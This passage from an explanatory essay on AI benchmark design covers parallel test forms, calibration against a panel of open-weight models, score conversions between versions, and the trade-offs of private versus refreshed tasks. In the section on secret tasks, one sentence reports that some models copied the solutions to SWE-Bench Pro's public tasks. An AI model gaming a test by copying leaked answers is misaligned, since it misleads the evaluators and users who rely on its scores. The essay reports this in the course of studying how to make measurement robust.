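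Parallel forms are harder to make. Shahidi and colleagues set aside about a fifth of their tasks using a code calculated from each task's identifier, so nobody could influence the choice. In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67 percent of the main tasks and 86 percent of those set aside, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed 35 percent of both. With only 24 tasks set aside, chance could explain the difference between Opus 4.7's two scores. To make three forms more alike, testers can estimate each task's difficulty with a few open-weight models and list the tasks in order of difficulty. They would then take the tasks three at a time and randomly assign one to each form.

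New tasks collected by the same method may not be as difficult as the originals. When Shahidi and colleagues later used the same database query to collect new tasks for that benchmark, the weakest of the four models passed 64 percent of them, compared with 35 percent of the original tasks. That model's harness had also changed, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference.

### Calibration and replacement

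Costa proposes repeatedly testing a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models. Testers can store these models and run them on their own machines, without sending the sealed tasks anywhere else.

The panel has to be fairly large. On a collection of six older benchmarks, Habba and colleagues got unstable predictions with 25 reference models and reliable ones with about 100, though 25 were enough on the subjects of MMLU. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent stretch takes 31 shared models in METR's case and 23 for the step from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. Variants of the same model add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

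Testing 30 models once on two forms of 400 tasks each takes 24,000 attempts, ten times as many as Shahidi and colleagues needed for a benchmark they revised over five rounds.

After calibration, the tasks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed for the life of the version. Habba and colleagues tried this by adding benchmarks one at a time and estimating difficulties and slopes only for the new questions. With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Estimating everything again after each addition was no more accurate, took more work, and changed the earlier models' estimated abilities. But any errors in the fixed values also persist. Testers would leave small errors in place until the next version, as metrologists do with the 1990 temperature scale, and then correct them all together.

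Before retiring form A, the testers run the panel on both A and its replacement, B. Suppose the panel's 25 models score on average 3.0 index points lower on B, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average is 2/√25 = 0.4, so the published conversion would be "add 3.0 ± 0.4". A new model that scores 160 on B, with a sampling error of 0.95, would score 163 on A's scale, with an error of √(0.95² + 0.4²), or about 1.03.

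For a single model, the conversion adds little uncertainty. But its error is the same for every model tested on B, so testing more new models does not average it out. If the true difference is 3.4, every new model's converted score will be 0.4 points too low. Testers should therefore publish the conversion error separately from each model's own error.

Some testers already run old and new versions of their tasks together. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models when it revised its tasks. Epoch AI rescored a selection of older models on the corrected version of FrontierMath, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

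CAISI connects old and new models by keeping older benchmarks in its overall scale. In July 2026, six of the scale's 15 benchmarks were "historical" ones, such as MMLU-Pro. But the set changes between versions. The May version had 16 benchmarks, and one of its current tests, ARC-AGI-2, is not on the July list. Anyone comparing a May score with a July score therefore needs to know which benchmarks each includes.

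### Private, refreshed and versioned tests

FrontierMath is mostly private. Since its revision in June 2026, it has had 338 problems, 12 of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. But OpenAI, whose models are tested on it, can read much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them.

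Those 50 questions let Epoch AI check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems OpenAI can read, but the check is weak. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error is 7 percentage points on the 50 hidden questions and 3 on the other 250, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 15 points.

Private tests can still change a conclusion. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI's tests included two that are not public, its own PortBench and the "semi-private" tasks of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not select them to get this result. Leaked tasks may not explain the gap, because the private tests also measure different skills.

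"Semi-private" means a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. Some exposure is hard to avoid, because testers usually have to send tasks to a company's servers to test its hosted model. Each sealed form can therefore be used for only a limited time, even if nobody publishes it.

LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, so newer models have less chance to memorise them. Costa considers such benchmarks promising but points out that each new set of questions must still be linked to the previous set.

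Artificial Analysis numbers each version of its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the best score was 50 when version 4.0 came out, compared with 73 on the previous version. VentureBeat describes the change as a way to leave room for future improvement.

Those two top scores are not enough to convert the others. An old score of 60 becomes 37 if the new version lowers every score by 23 points, but 41 if it shrinks every score in proportion. To decide between these conversions, Artificial Analysis would need to test models from across the range on both versions.

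Later updates differed greatly in size. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to work by agents. In August it replaced the models that grade the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. Version 4.3 included a new business automation test with private tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests. The version numbers help readers avoid mixing scores from different versions, but there were at least four versions between 4.0 and 5.0.1, so no score stayed current for long.

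National institutes have begun to share this work. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute used both private and public benchmarks in their joint evaluation of Kimi K3. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they called the results preliminary. Such institutes could maintain sealed forms, since they already keep private tests and do not sell models. They would also have to agree on the tasks' values, as the General Conference on Weights and Measures did for the triple point of water.

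### Secret tasks and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks secret helps protect them from leaks but makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could read only a handful of FrontierMath's problems, so they could not have found most of the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. Outsiders could audit the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, but some models copied the solutions.

Testers can keep each form of the test secret while it is in use and publish it when they retire it. Anyone could then look for faulty tasks, and the testers could correct old scores and the conversion to the next form. But errors may stay hidden during the years when people rely on the scores.

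In the meantime, testers could publish each model's result on each numbered task without releasing the task's text. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results on individual questions, which show how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Outsiders could then repeat the calibration and question any task that strong models fail more often than weak ones. They still couldn't see whether a hidden test checks for something the task's description omits. Independent auditors would have to read the sealed tasks, under a duty of confidentiality, to find such faults.

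Using results on individual tasks would also prevent a weighting problem. Ho and colleagues use average scores, partly because many benchmarks provide nothing more detailed. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight in their method, even though the questions were the same. Entering parallel forms as separate benchmarks would have the same effect.

Fresh tasks don't have to be kept secret for long, but their difficulty is unknown. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build new tests that would reproduce models' results on 14 existing benchmarks. The best tests ranked about 75 percent of model pairs in the same order as the existing benchmarks. The highest possible agreement was 91 percent, because the existing benchmarks partly disagree with one another.

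The new tests were much worse at reproducing the level of the scores. On a measure where 100 means exact agreement, the best one averaged about 23. Each agent had only three hours and a small budget, and had to imitate several benchmarks at once, so a careful team writing a single parallel form should do better. Even so, the results show why a new form needs its own calibration.

Testers could also generate tasks whose difficulty they can calculate in advance. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test made of generated sequences. To calibrate it, the test's designers run six language models on 379 fixed examples and calculate how much information each model needs to specify each further term. For Qwen3-14B, the figure is 0.55 when the sequence is the counting numbers and 10.62 when it alternates between two unrelated series of facts. Designers could use such figures to produce new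 sequences of a chosen difficulty. But the figures depend on the reference model, and it is not obvious how to calculate difficulty in advance for tasks such as repairing software or giving legal advice.

### Yesterday's idea of capability

A fixed set of tasks preserves its designers' view of what AI models should be able to do. Most of Zhu's ten anchors are sets of questions with short answers. A scale based only on these would miss much of the recent progress on long tasks, and might rank a knowledgeable model above one that is more useful at work. Costa recommends keeping many kinds of measurement instead of looking for one score to replace them.

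The procedure allows the tasks to change between versions, so a new form can include kinds of work that the old one left out. But there may be no single conversion between old and new scores that works for every model. Suppose the panel contains ten models built mainly for answering questions and ten built for long tasks, and the first ten score 9 index points lower on the new form while the others score 3 points lower. An average shift of 6 would be wrong for both groups, and testing more models of each kind would only estimate that average more precisely. The testers should then start a new scale and continue the old one alongside it while its tasks still distinguish between models, much as NAEP keeps a long-term series beside its main assessment.
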